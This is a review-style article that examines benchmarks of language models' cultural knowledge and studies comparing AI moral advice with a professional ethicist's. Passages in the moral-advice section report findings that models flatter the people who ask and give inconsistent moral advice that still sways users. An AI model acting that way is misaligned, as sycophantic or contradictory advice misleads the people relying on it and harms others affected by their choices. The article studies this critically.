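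The 2025 results therefore support only the claim that these models predicted the average rating better than almost any single participant's own rating did. The models may also predict it better than most people could if they tried, but the study doesn't test that. The claim also may not hold in other countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) reports a similar comparison across 90 societies, in which four models came closer to the local average than 46% to 82% of respondents did, depending on the model.

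### Inferring a group's shared answers

Strimling and colleagues treat the average rating as the norm, giving everyone's rating equal weight. Anthropologists have a more elaborate method, cultural consensus theory, for studying a group whose shared beliefs they don't know in advance. They use only the members' answers to infer both the shared answers and how closely each member agrees with them. The method assumes that people who know the shared answers will tend to agree with each other, while people who don't won't consistently agree with anyone.

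Suppose that Bea, Carl and Dee answer a long list of questions, and that their answers have only the group's shared view in common. The correlation between two people's answers is then the product of each person's correlation with the shared view. If the correlation is 0.72 between Bea and Carl, 0.54 between Bea and Dee, and 0.48 between Carl and Dee, the only positive solution for their correlations with the shared view is 0.9 for Bea, 0.8 for Carl and 0.6 for Dee. These are their scores, calculated without an answer key. The shared answer to each question is an average of their answers in which Bea's counts most and Dee's least.

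Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, applied this method to the World Values Survey, a large international survey of beliefs and attitudes. They used data from ten countries, including the United States, Japan, Germany and Mexico, and sorted the questions into 12 subject areas. Ten language models answered the same questions with six different prompts each, giving 60 sets of answers per country. Nine of the models were openly available, such as versions of Llama and Qwen, and the tenth was GPT-4o, so the results don't cover the strongest current models.

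With larger groups, the correlations never fit a single shared view perfectly. Pothugunta and Lalor therefore take the scores from the first principal component, as Epoch AI did with benchmark results, and rescale them so that the respondent at the 99th percentile gets 1. The models' answers go into the same table as the people's, so a model scores highly if it agrees with the dominant view among the human respondents.

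Some models scored higher than the average person in some areas. GPT-OSS:120B, an open model from OpenAI, was closest to the shared answers on corruption and religious values, and one of the larger Qwen models scored highly on economic values, ethical values and security. People scored highest on well-being, political participation, migration, social trust, and social values and norms. Social values and norms is the area most like Strimling and colleagues' test, although it covers general values rather than behaviour in particular situations.

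The method's name for these scores is "cultural competence", but they measure how closely a respondent agrees with the majority's pattern of answers. Pothugunta and Lalor warn that a higher score does not mean better cultural knowledge. An immigrant who understands both her neighbours' customs and her parents' may answer some questions like her parents and score lower than someone who knows only the neighbours' customs. The scoring formula also ignores the sign of a respondent's score on the principal component, so a person who consistently gave the opposite of the majority's answers would get a high score.

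The warning is especially clear for the questions about well-being, which ask how often the respondent's family has gone without enough food, needed medicine or a cash income in the past year. In a country where most people answer "never", a respondent whose family has gone hungry gets a lower score for answering truthfully. Pothugunta and Lalor suggest that people did better in areas like this one because lived experience is hard for models to reproduce. They may be right, but a question about what happened to one family is a poor test of anyone's knowledge of a culture.

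Pothugunta and Lalor also inferred the shared answers separately for people and for models, and counted how often the two matched. On corruption, they matched for 80% of the questions in the five ethnically diverse countries and 88% in the five more homogeneous ones. On science and technology, the figures were 36% and 48%. In both areas, the models' answers agreed with each other more than people's did. Pothugunta and Lalor are concerned that models make societies look more uniform than they are. On science and technology, the models' answers also agreed with each other on points where most people answered differently.

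The concern is reasonable, but this comparison probably exaggerates how uniform the models' answers are, because it mixes two tasks, as the American study did. People answered for themselves, while most of the prompts asked the models how someone from the country would answer. If sixty Japanese people were asked how a typical Japanese person would answer, they would probably agree more than sixty people giving their own opinions. The 60 sets of model answers also came from only ten models, and a model given six similar prompts will often repeat itself.

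## Knowing about other cultures and acting on that knowledge

In the American survey, every question named the behaviour and the place, and the model only had to estimate a rating. Someone who advises people from other cultures has to know the relevant custom, work out what it implies in a particular situation, and often notice without being told that a custom matters. Researchers have built tests for each of these abilities and call nearly all of them tests of cultural knowledge or cultural competence.

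Recall of facts is the easiest ability to test. For example, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *CulturalBench*, asked what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats. (The answer is a packet of tissues.)

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can apply a norm in a described situation. In one scenario, the model plays an employee in an Iranian office. The boss gets up to pour some coffee and asks whether the employee wants any. Persian etiquette calls for a polite refusal at first.

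*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice that a norm matters when the question doesn't mention it. For example, a user whose earlier conversations show that she defers to her elders might ask for medical advice. A suitable answer would take the elders into account.

### Recalling facts about a country

CulturalBench has 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions, on topics from food to greetings. People wrote the questions from their own experience, with some help from an AI system, and five people from each place answered them. Chiu and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer. In the easier version, models choose among four options. In the harder version, they judge each option true or false and get the point only if all four judgements are right.

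OpenAI's o1, the best model tested, scored 89.6% on the easier version and 61.4% on the harder one, against a human baseline of 92.4% on both. The scoring rule alone could explain o1's drop. If a model judges each option correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all four right with probability *p*⁴. A model that was right 88.5% of the time on each option would therefore score about 61% (0.885⁴ ≈ 0.61).

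The human baseline may also be too high. If it comes from the same five people whose votes set the answer key, their average score is bound to be high, because each answer in the key is one that at least four of them chose.

A crude method that ignored the question and picked the option most closely associated with the country's name scored 40.4% on the easier version, compared with 25% for guessing. Models found questions with several right answers much harder. For instance, people in China use both chopsticks and spoons. On the 142 such questions, o1 scored 45.5 points lower than on the rest, while people scored only 6.1 points lower. A model that gives only the most typical answer can do well on most of CulturalBench while still stereotyping a country.

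These scores are for models that are now old. BLEnD, another benchmark from 2024, has more recent results. Its questions include which snack is most common among schoolchildren in a given country. Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, extended it to 33 combinations of language and place and ran a competition on it. The best team scored 94.8% on the new multiple-choice questions. When systems had to write short answers instead, the best team scored 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspected that newer models had trained on BLEnD, because some systems got perfect scores for certain places on the old questions, so they reported results on the new questions separately.

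The multiple-choice version overstates what models know, because each wrong option reflects another country's customs and a model can often rule it out without knowing the right answer. The short-answer version understates their knowledge, because a reply has to match an answer from a small group of locals, usually about five. If one local in ten would give a particular answer, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five gave it. Differences in wording cause further scoring errors. When human raters checked one team's Persian answers, they put the score 18 points higher than the automatic scorer did.

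Scores also vary by place. GPT-4.1's short answers were right 85.2% of the time for Singapore in English, but 31.2% for Morocco in Arabic. Asking about Morocco in English raised the score to 43.4%, so language explains part of the gap. Morocco's score was also among GPT-4.1's lower ones in the multiple-choice version, at 84.9%, so missing knowledge probably explains some of the gap too.

Some tests presented as measures of cultural competence are tests of recall. In *CultureSynth*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define cultural competence as the ability to understand and adapt to multicultural contexts. But a language model generated their questions in seven languages from sources such as Wikipedia, and a model judge compared each answer with a baseline model's answer. The score is wins minus losses, divided by the number of questions. A model with 60 wins, 30 losses and 10 ties scores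 0.3, which shows that it is better than the baseline model at such questions but doesn't compare it with people. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model needs three billion parameters for basic cultural competence, but their results support only the narrower claim that smaller models give worse answers to encyclopaedia-style questions.

### Applying what one knows

Lin, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built *CulturALL* with questions closer to what people need in daily life. It has 2,610 questions in 14 languages, covering 51 regions and 16 topics. One question, written in Chinese, requires the model to identify a festival in late August, recall its customs and the symbolism of different flowers, and use all of this in its reply. Other topics include visa rules and payment methods in shops. CulturALL therefore tests practical local knowledge in general, and social norms are only one part of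 it.

Fifteen volunteers wrote questions from their own experience or adapted ideas from other languages. GPT-4o also wrote short scenarios based on questions from older tests, including CulturalBench, and on posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. Three models then answered each question. If two or more got it right, a volunteer tried to make it harder, for example by replacing Hong Kong with a little-known hiking trail there or by combining two facts. Other volunteers reviewed the questions, accepting 75.0%, revising 8.1% and rejecting 16.9%. Finally, Lin and colleagues removed every question that all 15 model configurations answered correctly.

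Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search did best, at 44.5%. Without web search it scored 37.9%, about the same as GPT-5 (37.6%) and Claude Opus 4 (36.7%). These models date from 2025, so current models may do better.

The test's makers selected for questions that models get wrong, so the scores don't show that models fail most everyday questions about other cultures. If the makers removed 500 questions at the last step, putting them back would raise Gemini's score from 44% to 53%. The selection would also bias a comparison in favour of people, but no people took the test, so 44% could be far below what a local would get or, on questions about obscure regulations, above it.

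Lin and colleagues report how scores vary by language but not by region. Serbian questions were relatively easy for models and Japanese ones were hard. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 69.8% in Bengali, compared with 33.7% overall. However, each language has its own questions, mostly written by different people. The volunteer for Serbian was a native speaker, while the one for Japanese was a Chinese national who had studied the language for ten years and lived in Japan for one. The Japanese questions may be harder or contain more mistakes. Scores from local people in each region would help distinguish difficult questions from gaps in the models' knowledge.

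*CulturalMenuBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about food from different cultures, compares models with people. GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, scored 81.4%, while five people averaged 86.9% on a sample of 350 questions. The five had backgrounds in different cuisines, but all scored between 86.0% and 87.4%, and their majority vote was no better than their average. They agreed with each other more often (0.946) than with the answer key, so they must have shared many of the answers that were marked wrong. In some of these cases, the key may be wrong.

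The etiquette test by Gohari Sadr and colleagues has a more informative human comparison. It concerns taarof, the Persian system of ritual politeness, in which people often say things they don't mean. When an Iranian taxi driver says the ride is free, the passenger should insist on paying. Taarof is expected in about 70% of the test's 450 scenarios and would be out of place in the rest. For example, a chief executive who declined a traditional drink an employee had brought for everyone might seem disrespectful. GPT-4 compared each reply with the expected behaviour, and its verdicts agreed with human ones on 94% of a sample of 50.

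| Group | Correct when taarof is expected (%) | Correct when taarof is out of place (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 native Persian speakers | 81.8 | 90.9 |
| 11 heritage speakers | 60.0 | 87.3 |
| 11 non-Iranians | 42.3 | 81.8 |
| Five language models | 34 to 42 | 76 to 93 |

The models did about as well as people with no Iranian background. All five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, are old, so the results can't show how current models compare with Iranians. A model that scored 65% would beat heritage speakers but still be far behind native speakers.

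The clearest evidence that models can have cultural knowledge without using it comes from changing the language of the prompts. When the same scenarios were presented in Persian instead of English, DeepSeek V3's score on those that call for taarof rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, and GPT-4o's rose by 33.1 points. The models evidently had much of the relevant knowledge but failed to use it in English, even though the English prompts said the scene took place in Iran. Some of the gain may come from stock polite phrases that a model produces automatically in Persian.

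Removing the mention of Iran from the English prompts made little difference to the larger models, so they apparently relied little on where the scene took place.

Llama 3's replies were often polite without following Persian etiquette. A standard classifier rated 84.5% of them as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% did what the etiquette requires. A typical error was to thank someone warmly for an offer and accept it at once.

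### Noticing that a norm matters

People who ask for advice rarely say which customs they follow, so CCBENCH-Health, the medical version of the test by Varadarajan and colleagues, leaves the user's norms implicit. It has 60 invented users from six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. The norms come from Mosaica, a resource in which cultural experts describe communities' attitudes to health, family, diet and dying.

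Users from the same culture don't all follow the same norms. For each cultural value *v*, a user *k* is randomly assigned either A_k(v) = +1 (holds it) or −1 (doesn't). The user's attitude to a norm *N* is the average over the set of values V_N behind it:

μ_k(N) = (1/|V_N|) Σ A_k(v), summed over the values in V_N.

The user follows the norm if the average is positive, avoids it if negative, and is neutral if it is zero. For example, the Afghan norm of hesitating to ask a doctor questions is based on two values: respect for authority, and politeness and harmony. A user who holds both values follows the norm, one who holds neither avoids it, and one who holds only one is neutral. A model that guesses a user's preferences from their background alone will therefore often be wrong.

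GPT-5.2 then wrote 18 earlier conversations for each user, three of them about health. The researchers filtered out statements such as "I am from Nepal" but allowed indirect cues, such as a greeting of "Namaste" or a remark about eating halal food. Some norms show only in how the user talks, such as a reluctance to discuss reproductive health, and others in what the user says about their life, such as leaving decisions to elders. The model under test receives these conversations followed by one of 52 real questions from health forums.

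To score the answer, GPT-5.2 writes a checklist with one recommendation for each norm that the user follows or avoids, then checks how many the answer satisfies. The follow rate (F), which measures cultural sensitivity, is the share of recommendations satisfied for norms the user follows. The avoid rate (A), which measures resistance to stereotyping, is the corresponding share for norms the user avoids. The overall competence score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2FA/(F + A), which is low if either rate is low.

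A simplified example shows why the rates have to be separate. Suppose ten users with the same background ask whether to have an operation. Five want their families to share in the decision and five want to decide alone.

| How the model answers | Follow rate (%) | Avoid rate (%) | Share of users it suits (%) | Harmonic mean (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells everyone to decide for themselves | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
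| Tells everyone to let the family decide | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin for each user | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fits the advice to each user | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The model in the first row gives everyone the standard Western answer. It looks perfect at resisting stereotypes, because it never assumes that a user follows a traditional norm, but it hasn't noticed anything about the five users it suits. The harmonic mean exposes this model but gives a coin toss 50%. A better check is to compare each rate with what the same model gets without seeing the earlier conversations, which Varadarajan and colleagues also measured. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

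| What GPT-5.2 received | Follow rate (%) | Avoid rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The health question only | 3.5 | 47.3 |
| The question and the earlier conversations | 6.5 | 51.7 |
| The same, with an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| The user's norms, spelled out | 22.2 | 50.9 |

With only the question and no information about the user, GPT-5.2 had an avoid rate of 47.3%, so nearly all of its resistance to stereotyping came from its usual way of answering. Adding the conversations raised its avoid rate by only 4.4 points and its follow rate by 3.0, so the model made little use of them either to avoid norms or to follow them. Varadarajan and colleagues emphasise instead that models are much better at avoiding norms than at following them.

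When the norms were spelled out, GPT-5.2 no longer had to notice them, and its follow rate rose to 22.2%, more than three times its rate with the conversations. Failing to notice the norms therefore explains part of its low score, but even when told what the user wanted, it still missed more than three quarters of the recommendations.

Its avoid rate did not improve, and other models' avoid rates got worse. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the explicit list instead of the conversations raised its follow rate from 4.9% to 26.7% but lowered its avoid rate from 45.3% to 39.4%. DeepSeek-R1's avoid rate fell from 46.0% to 27.7%. Mentioning a norm that the user rejects may have made these models more likely to bring it up.

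The absolute scores are hard to interpret because the checklists are demanding. The average Chinese user follows 7.8 norms and avoids 7.9, so the ideal answer to every question would reflect about 16 preferences. A good doctor answering a question about a rash would probably ignore most of them. No human took the test, so we can't tell whether a 6.5% follow rate is poor or normal.

The scoring is also noisy. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 74% of a sample of responses, and GPT-5.2's scores matched theirs on 64% and 62%. GPT-5.2 also generated the conversations and the checklists, so the results depend heavily on how one model represents six cultures. The differences between conditions are better evidence than the scores themselves, since most of these problems affect every condition.

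Calling the usual answer a "Western default" is also partly an assumption. None of the invented users is Western, and the usual answer may just reflect the style of medical websites written for everyone. Adding users who follow or avoid typical American norms would test this. If the default is Western, models should have a high follow rate for these users without seeing any conversations.

### The anthropological criticism

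Unlike most tests, the one by Varadarajan and colleagues allows for differences among people from the same culture. In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) examined 20 cultural benchmarks and identified six recurring problems. Much of the material comes from platforms such as Reddit, whose users are disproportionately Western, male and urban. A few annotators often represent a whole society, and some tests reduce moral views to survey scales. The other three problems bear more directly on what a cultural score means.

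CulturALL defines a cultural group as the population of one country or region. This would put a Basque fisherman and a Madrid lawyer in the same group, and split a Kurdish family living on both sides of a border into two. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that religion, age, class and education also shape a person's culture.

**Benchmarks accept one right answer even where members of a culture disagree.** Test makers often treat disagreement about norms as noise, although anthropologists see it as a normal part of a culture. In their final check, Chiu and colleagues kept 1,696 of more than 3,000 questions, dropping the over 40% that failed to get four matching votes out of five. Some of those questions were probably unclear, or concerned a region that the five people didn't know. Others must have been about customs on which people differ, where an adviser would need the most care. Even on taarof,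 native speakers' replies failed to match the expected behaviour almost a fifth of the time. A model trained on the academic literature behind the taarof scenarios could outscore native speakers by following that literature more closely than Iranians do.

**The questions lack context.** Whether a reply is suitable can depend on tone, the history between two people and who has power over whom. Most tests leave these out. They also tend to allow only one reply, although a sensible person who was unsure about a family's customs would ask first. On CulturALL, a model that asked how the user's family celebrates a festival would get no credit.

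These criticisms do not apply equally to all benchmarks. In a table, AlKhamissi and colleagues mark six benchmarks as using countries in place of cultures, six as assuming consensus and four as lacking context. The table probably understates the problem, since CulturalBench is not marked for either of the first two faults even though it sorts its questions by country and requires near-agreement among annotators.

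The best reply is that simple tests can still detect missing knowledge. If most people in a country eat dinner at nine, a model that gives six as the usual time is wrong, even though some families eat at six. Ousidhoum and colleagues accept that national borders are a narrow way to define culture, but defend them as a practical choice that let them cover many places. That choice made it possible to find that GPT-4.1 does much worse on Morocco than on Singapore. AlKhamissi and colleagues also accept that nationality can be one useful category among several.

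This defence works better for low scores than for high ones. Unless scoring errors explain it, a low score on facts is good evidence that a model will give poor advice about a place, because it can't apply a custom it doesn't know. But a model with a high score may still ignore a custom when it matters, as GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 did with taarof in English.

### What a superhuman score would look like

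The choice of human baseline matters especially for claims about many cultures at once. Suppose there were ten tests like the one on taarof, each for a different culture, and everyone scored 82% on their own culture's test and 42% on the others, roughly what native speakers and non-Iranians scored on the taarof test. Each person's average would be (82 + 9 × 42)/10 = 46%. A model that scored 60% on every test would have a higher average than any person, but it would do worse than the local people in all ten cultures.

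Both comparisons are useful. Beating every individual's average would show unusual breadth, which would matter to a company that needs one system for ten countries. But someone in Tehran who wants advice about an Iranian colleague can ask an Iranian, so local people are the right baseline for the claim that a model understands a culture better than people do. For advice between cultures, such as a Nepali patient's questions to an Australian clinic, the best comparison would be a professional with long experience of both, such as a medical interpreter or a community nurse.

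The model would have to beat such people in each culture separately, since a high average could hide a failure like GPT-4.1's on Morocco. It would need high scores for recall, application and noticing, and would have to perform as well when the language of the question changes. On a test like CCBENCH-Health, its follow rate and avoid rate would both have to exceed the professionals' rates and rise clearly when the model was given the user's earlier conversations. People from that culture should judge the answers without knowing who wrote them, and researchers should report how much the judges disagree.

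None of these tests has produced that pattern. CulturALL and CCBENCH-Health have no human scores. On taarof, models scored well below native speakers, and on CulturalMenuBench the best model was about five points behind people who were not locals of every cuisine. Most of the models in these studies are older than today's best, so the tests with the most revealing human comparisons need to be rerun to show how large the gap is now.

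## Moral advice that readers rate above an ethicist's

Researchers can check a model's grasp of Persian etiquette against what Iranians do, but they have no comparable answer key for advice on a moral dilemma, so several teams have asked readers to judge the advice. In the best-known of these studies, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. Their result is part of the support for Hagendorff's claim that models are superhuman at evaluating moral situations.

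The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes a study in which 900 people in the United States rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the ethicist Appiah's, with no clear difference in nuance. The raters didn't know that an AI had written some of the advice, although they could often identify which text was the AI's. In a first study, 501 American adults rated explanations of moral judgements and slightly preferred GPT-3.5-turbo's to those written by other participants.

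The lead over Appiah was apparently small too. In PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, a researcher named Maier says people rated the model's advice only "slightly more" moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and warns that advice can seem compelling without being sound. The study's title also became more cautious. In the preprint's title, GPT-4o "outperforms" an expert ethicist in moral guidance, while in the published version's it "rivals" one in "perceived" expertise.

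The result extends beyond Appiah. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took 50 questions from ten well-known columns and showed each of 404 people one question with two answers, one from the columnist and one from ChatGPT. People found ChatGPT's answers more balanced, complete and empathetic.

### What the ratings measure

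Raters had no answer key and reported how correct the advice seemed to them, so the correctness ratings measure perceived quality, not accuracy. These ratings are still useful, because people are unlikely to follow advice that seems thoughtless, and most readers would notice a reply that missed the point of the letter. But when both replies are competent, a small difference in their ratings can come from something other than better judgement.

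In Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (July 2026), Christian Terwiesch of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School says Appiah attributes a similar result to the model's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average" through its broad training.

The example of Ana, who knows about her colleague's false expense claims, shows how an average view could win. Suppose readers place the right response on a scale from 0 (keep quiet) to 10 (report him today), and rate advice lower the further it is from their own view. A reader with view *v* gives advice *a* a rating of 7 − 0.1(a − v)². If readers' views have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

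average rating = 7 − 0.1[(a − μ)² + σ²].

With μ = 5 and σ = 2, advice at 5 gets an average rating of 6.6. An ethicist who recommends 8 after long thought gets 5.7, whether or not 8 is wiser than the average view. Real ratings surely depend on more than agreement, but to the extent that agreement matters, a writer who knows what most people find acceptable has an advantage. Strimling and colleagues' survey suggests that models are good at identifying what most people find acceptable.

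### Tone, length and flattery

Dillion and colleagues examined tone and found that GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah. The Decoder reports that this could explain part of the higher ratings, but not all of them.

Length is another possible explanation. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, had 286 American adults compare ten pairs of short explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong, one by GPT-4 and one by an undergraduate. The students' explanations were the best from a class of 68, while GPT-4's were its first attempts. People agreed more with GPT-4's explanation in about two more of the ten pairs than with the student's. They also rated GPT-4's explanations as more intelligent and trustworthy, but no more compassionate.

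However, GPT-4's explanations were longer than the students' (405 characters on average, compared with 324), even after Aharoni and colleagues had capped their length. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the higher ratings to style.

In a pilot study reported in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tried to reduce differences in style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example. GPT-4 then answered 20 letters from his column. Readers who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's advice 0.11 points more useful than Appiah's on a seven-point scale, with a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.48. When they had to choose between the two replies, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time.

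This lead is so small that style could explain much of GPT-4o's advantage in the Dillion study, although the model, letters and questions also differed. An example reply also doesn't make two writers equally persuasive. Terwiesch told Scientific American that it is hard to separate the appeal of a model's moral advice from its delivery, because a persuasive adviser can also persuade people that the advice is good.

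The letters in the pilot had all appeared after GPT-4's release, but Meincke and colleagues warn that GPT-4o's training data overlap at least partly in time with the letters in the Dillion study. If GPT-4o was trained on some of Appiah's published replies, it could have reused his reasons and worded them more appealingly. Its higher ratings would then be weak evidence of how well it handles a new dilemma.

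Models may also flatter the person who asks. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites a finding by Cheng and colleagues that models' advice was more sycophantic than advice from a crowd of people. Flattery explains why users like the advice they receive better than it explains these ratings, because the raters hadn't written the letters and had less reason to want the letter writer to be right.

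### When readers suspect an AI

Experiments suggest that readers judge text less favorably when they believe AI wrote it. This is evidence against the simplest objection to the Dillion result, which is that people are in awe of AI and approve of whatever it writes.

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models. Some scenarios had no moral stakes. Others were "impersonal" dilemmas, such as diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, or "personal" ones, such as pushing someone off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Another 153 people read the answers and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, earning a small payment for every correct guess. They also reported whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification.

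These readers identified the source correctly 64% of the time when the AI answers came from the older model and 71% when they came from the newer one. They had no overall preference for human answers. They agreed more with the human answers on scenarios without moral stakes and more with the AI answers on personal dilemmas. But they tended to agree less with answers they believed an AI had written, whether or not one had.

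The disagreement might cause the belief, since a reader who dislikes an answer may guess that a machine wrote it. The main experiment by Meincke and colleagues avoids this problem because they randomly assigned which readers saw the sources. Readers who saw the sources chose ChatGPT's reply 46.8% of the time, while readers who saw the same replies without labels chose it 53.7% of the time.

People therefore seem to rate advice lower when they suspect an AI wrote it. If this bias affected the Dillion ratings at all, it probably reduced GPT-4o's lead, so awe of AI is a poor explanation for that lead. Tone, length or closeness to the average view could still raise ratings, regardless of who readers think wrote the advice.

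Garcia and colleagues suggest that readers preferred the AI on personal dilemmas because its answers seemed more reasoned. Another possible reason is that the AI gave the popular verdict more often. Half of the agreement score came from agreement with the yes-or-no verdict, and on these dilemmas the newer model approved of sacrificing someone less often than people did. Suppose 70% of people think it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge. A randomly chosen reader and a randomly chosen human writer will reach the same verdict 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model that always says it is wrong will match 70% of readers, so it will lead by 12 points even if its reasons are no better.

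Readers in the experiment were more likely to think an answer was AI-written if it was longer, had no typos or avoided the first person, but none of these features consistently predicted whether they agreed with it. Garcia and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers and add typos. Readers of the new versions no longer leaned towards the AI on personal dilemmas, which Garcia and colleagues take as a sign that linguistic quality matters. This is weak evidence, because the older model's lead on those dilemmas hadn't been statistically clear.

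### How opinions change once people see the advice

In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues divided 642 people recruited online into three groups and gave each person five of the 20 letters. The groups differed in what else they saw.

| What readers saw | Question | Chose the AI (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The letter only | Would you prefer advice from a human expert or an AI? | 27.4 |
| The letter and both replies, with their sources | Which advice is more useful? | 46.8 |
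| The letter and both replies, without their sources | Which advice is more useful? | 53.7 |

Meincke and colleagues conclude that people's aversion to AI advice weakens once they see how good it is. That may be true, but the first and second groups answered different questions, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that the new wording may explain part of the increase from 27.4% to 46.8%. Someone can find ChatGPT's reply more useful and still prefer to consult a human, perhaps to ask follow-up questions or hold someone responsible. The second and third groups answered the same question, so wording can't explain the difference of about seven points between them, which estimates the effect of showing the source.

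The 53.7% is an average over letters that varied a lot. According to the study's statistical model, the log-odds of choosing the AI's unlabelled reply were about 0.17 for a typical letter, with a standard deviation of 0.62 between letters. For a letter that differs from the typical one by *u*, the expected share of readers choosing the AI is

p = 1/(1 + e^−(0.17 + u)).

This gives 39% for a letter one standard deviation below the typical one and 69% for a letter one standard deviation above. If the differences between letters follow a normal distribution, most readers would prefer Appiah's reply on about four letters in ten. With only 20 letters, the results are also consistent with an even split across the whole column.

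On four letters, GPT-4 did worse among readers who saw both labelled replies than among those who saw only the letter. These letters concerned less emotional matters, such as whether one may move other people's unattended beach gear. Appiah told the letter writers clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. Hedging may therefore have lost GPT-4 some support, so it is unlikely to explain GPT-4's success on other letters. Meincke and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

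### What would be evidence of expertise

The models in all these studies are now old. Current models may well get higher ratings, but a larger lead in perceived quality would not show whether their advice is better. Three kinds of study could help answer that question.

The first is a blind comparison by ethicists, who should be better than most readers at noticing a weak argument in good prose. The Wharton pilot included 17 experts, mostly academics and some clergy. Eleven of them chose between pairs of replies and picked GPT-4's 55.5% of the time. Meincke and colleagues write that this part of their work established that experts value the two sources equally, but the 95% interval runs from about 34% to 75%, so experts could clearly prefer either adviser. A study would need about 400 independent judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 57%.

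Even a large panel might not settle the matter, because experts disagree. In *Disagreements in Medical Ethics Question Answering Between Large Language Models and Physicians*, twelve physicians answered overlapping sets of difficult questions written by language models. They agreed with one another 55.9% of the time and with the models 57.9% of the time. The models agreed with each other 76.8% of the time, which the paper presents as a sign of their potential as consultants. But models often share mistakes, as they did when predicting American norms. Ethicists would provide better evidence if they also identified specific faults in each reply, such as overlooking someone affected.

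Some experts already view AI's ethical advice favourably. In *Meet your new medical ethicist*, Sokol (2025), a medical ethicist, calls ChatGPT "a credible ethics adviser" for doctors, though he recommends a second opinion from a human on important matters. His expertise gives his opinion some weight, but it is one person's assessment and he knew he was judging an AI.

The second kind of study would randomly assign people with real dilemmas to get advice from a model or an ethicist, then ask them months later what they did and whether they regret it. In the comparisons with Appiah, readers judged replies to other people's letters, and Meincke and colleagues note that their study measured immediate preferences instead of decisions over time. People do appear to act on models' advice. *Tailored to you* cites a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice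 on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations with it.

However, satisfaction alone would be a poor measure of moral advice. If a model tells Ana that she can keep quiet, she may be happy a year later while her employer is still paying for the false claims, so researchers would also need to ask the people her decision affected. This is especially important for sycophantic advice, because Cheng and colleagues, also cited in *Tailored to you*, found that such advice can make people less inclined to help others.

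The third approach is to put known faults into the advice and see whether ratings fall. For example, researchers could take a sound reply to Ana, write a second version that ignores the risk that another employee will be blamed, and then write each version in both plain and polished prose. The ratings in this table are invented.

| Version of the reply | Plain wording | Polished wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
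| Sound | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Contains the fault | 4.8 | 5.4 |

In this example, polish adds 0.6 points and soundness adds 0.2, so readers prefer the polished reply with the fault to the plain reply without it. A small lead over an ethicist on such ratings would be very weak evidence of better moral judgement. If the fault lowered ratings by two points and polish hardly affected them, the same lead would be much stronger evidence.

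*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* comes closest to this test. It reports that ChatGPT gave inconsistent moral advice that still influenced people's judgment. When two pieces of advice on the same issue contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so people who follow whichever one they receive will sometimes follow bad advice.

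## Moral judgement when the wording or the irrelevant details change

A model that judges acts by their moral content should not change its verdict when a case is rewritten in ways that don't matter morally. An early test of this used ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. Part of it consists of short first-person statements, such as "I poured the hot coffee into the cup", which the test-taker labels as wrong or not wrong.

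In *Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics*, Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman (2022) first got GPT-3 to beat people on these statements. They normally gave it 32 randomly chosen, labelled examples before each new case. When they favoured examples that shared words with the new case, its accuracy rose from 92.5% to 94.5%, above the 93.7% scored by online workers.

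That lead is weak evidence about moral judgement. The workers also explained their answers, and 10.9% of their errors turned out to be misclicks. Without those, they would have scored about 94.4%. Another 44.2% of their errors came from different assumptions about the situation. GPT-3's errors were stranger, and more than half of them were on cases where every worker agreed with the label. For instance, it labelled packing a dog into a suitcase as not wrong.

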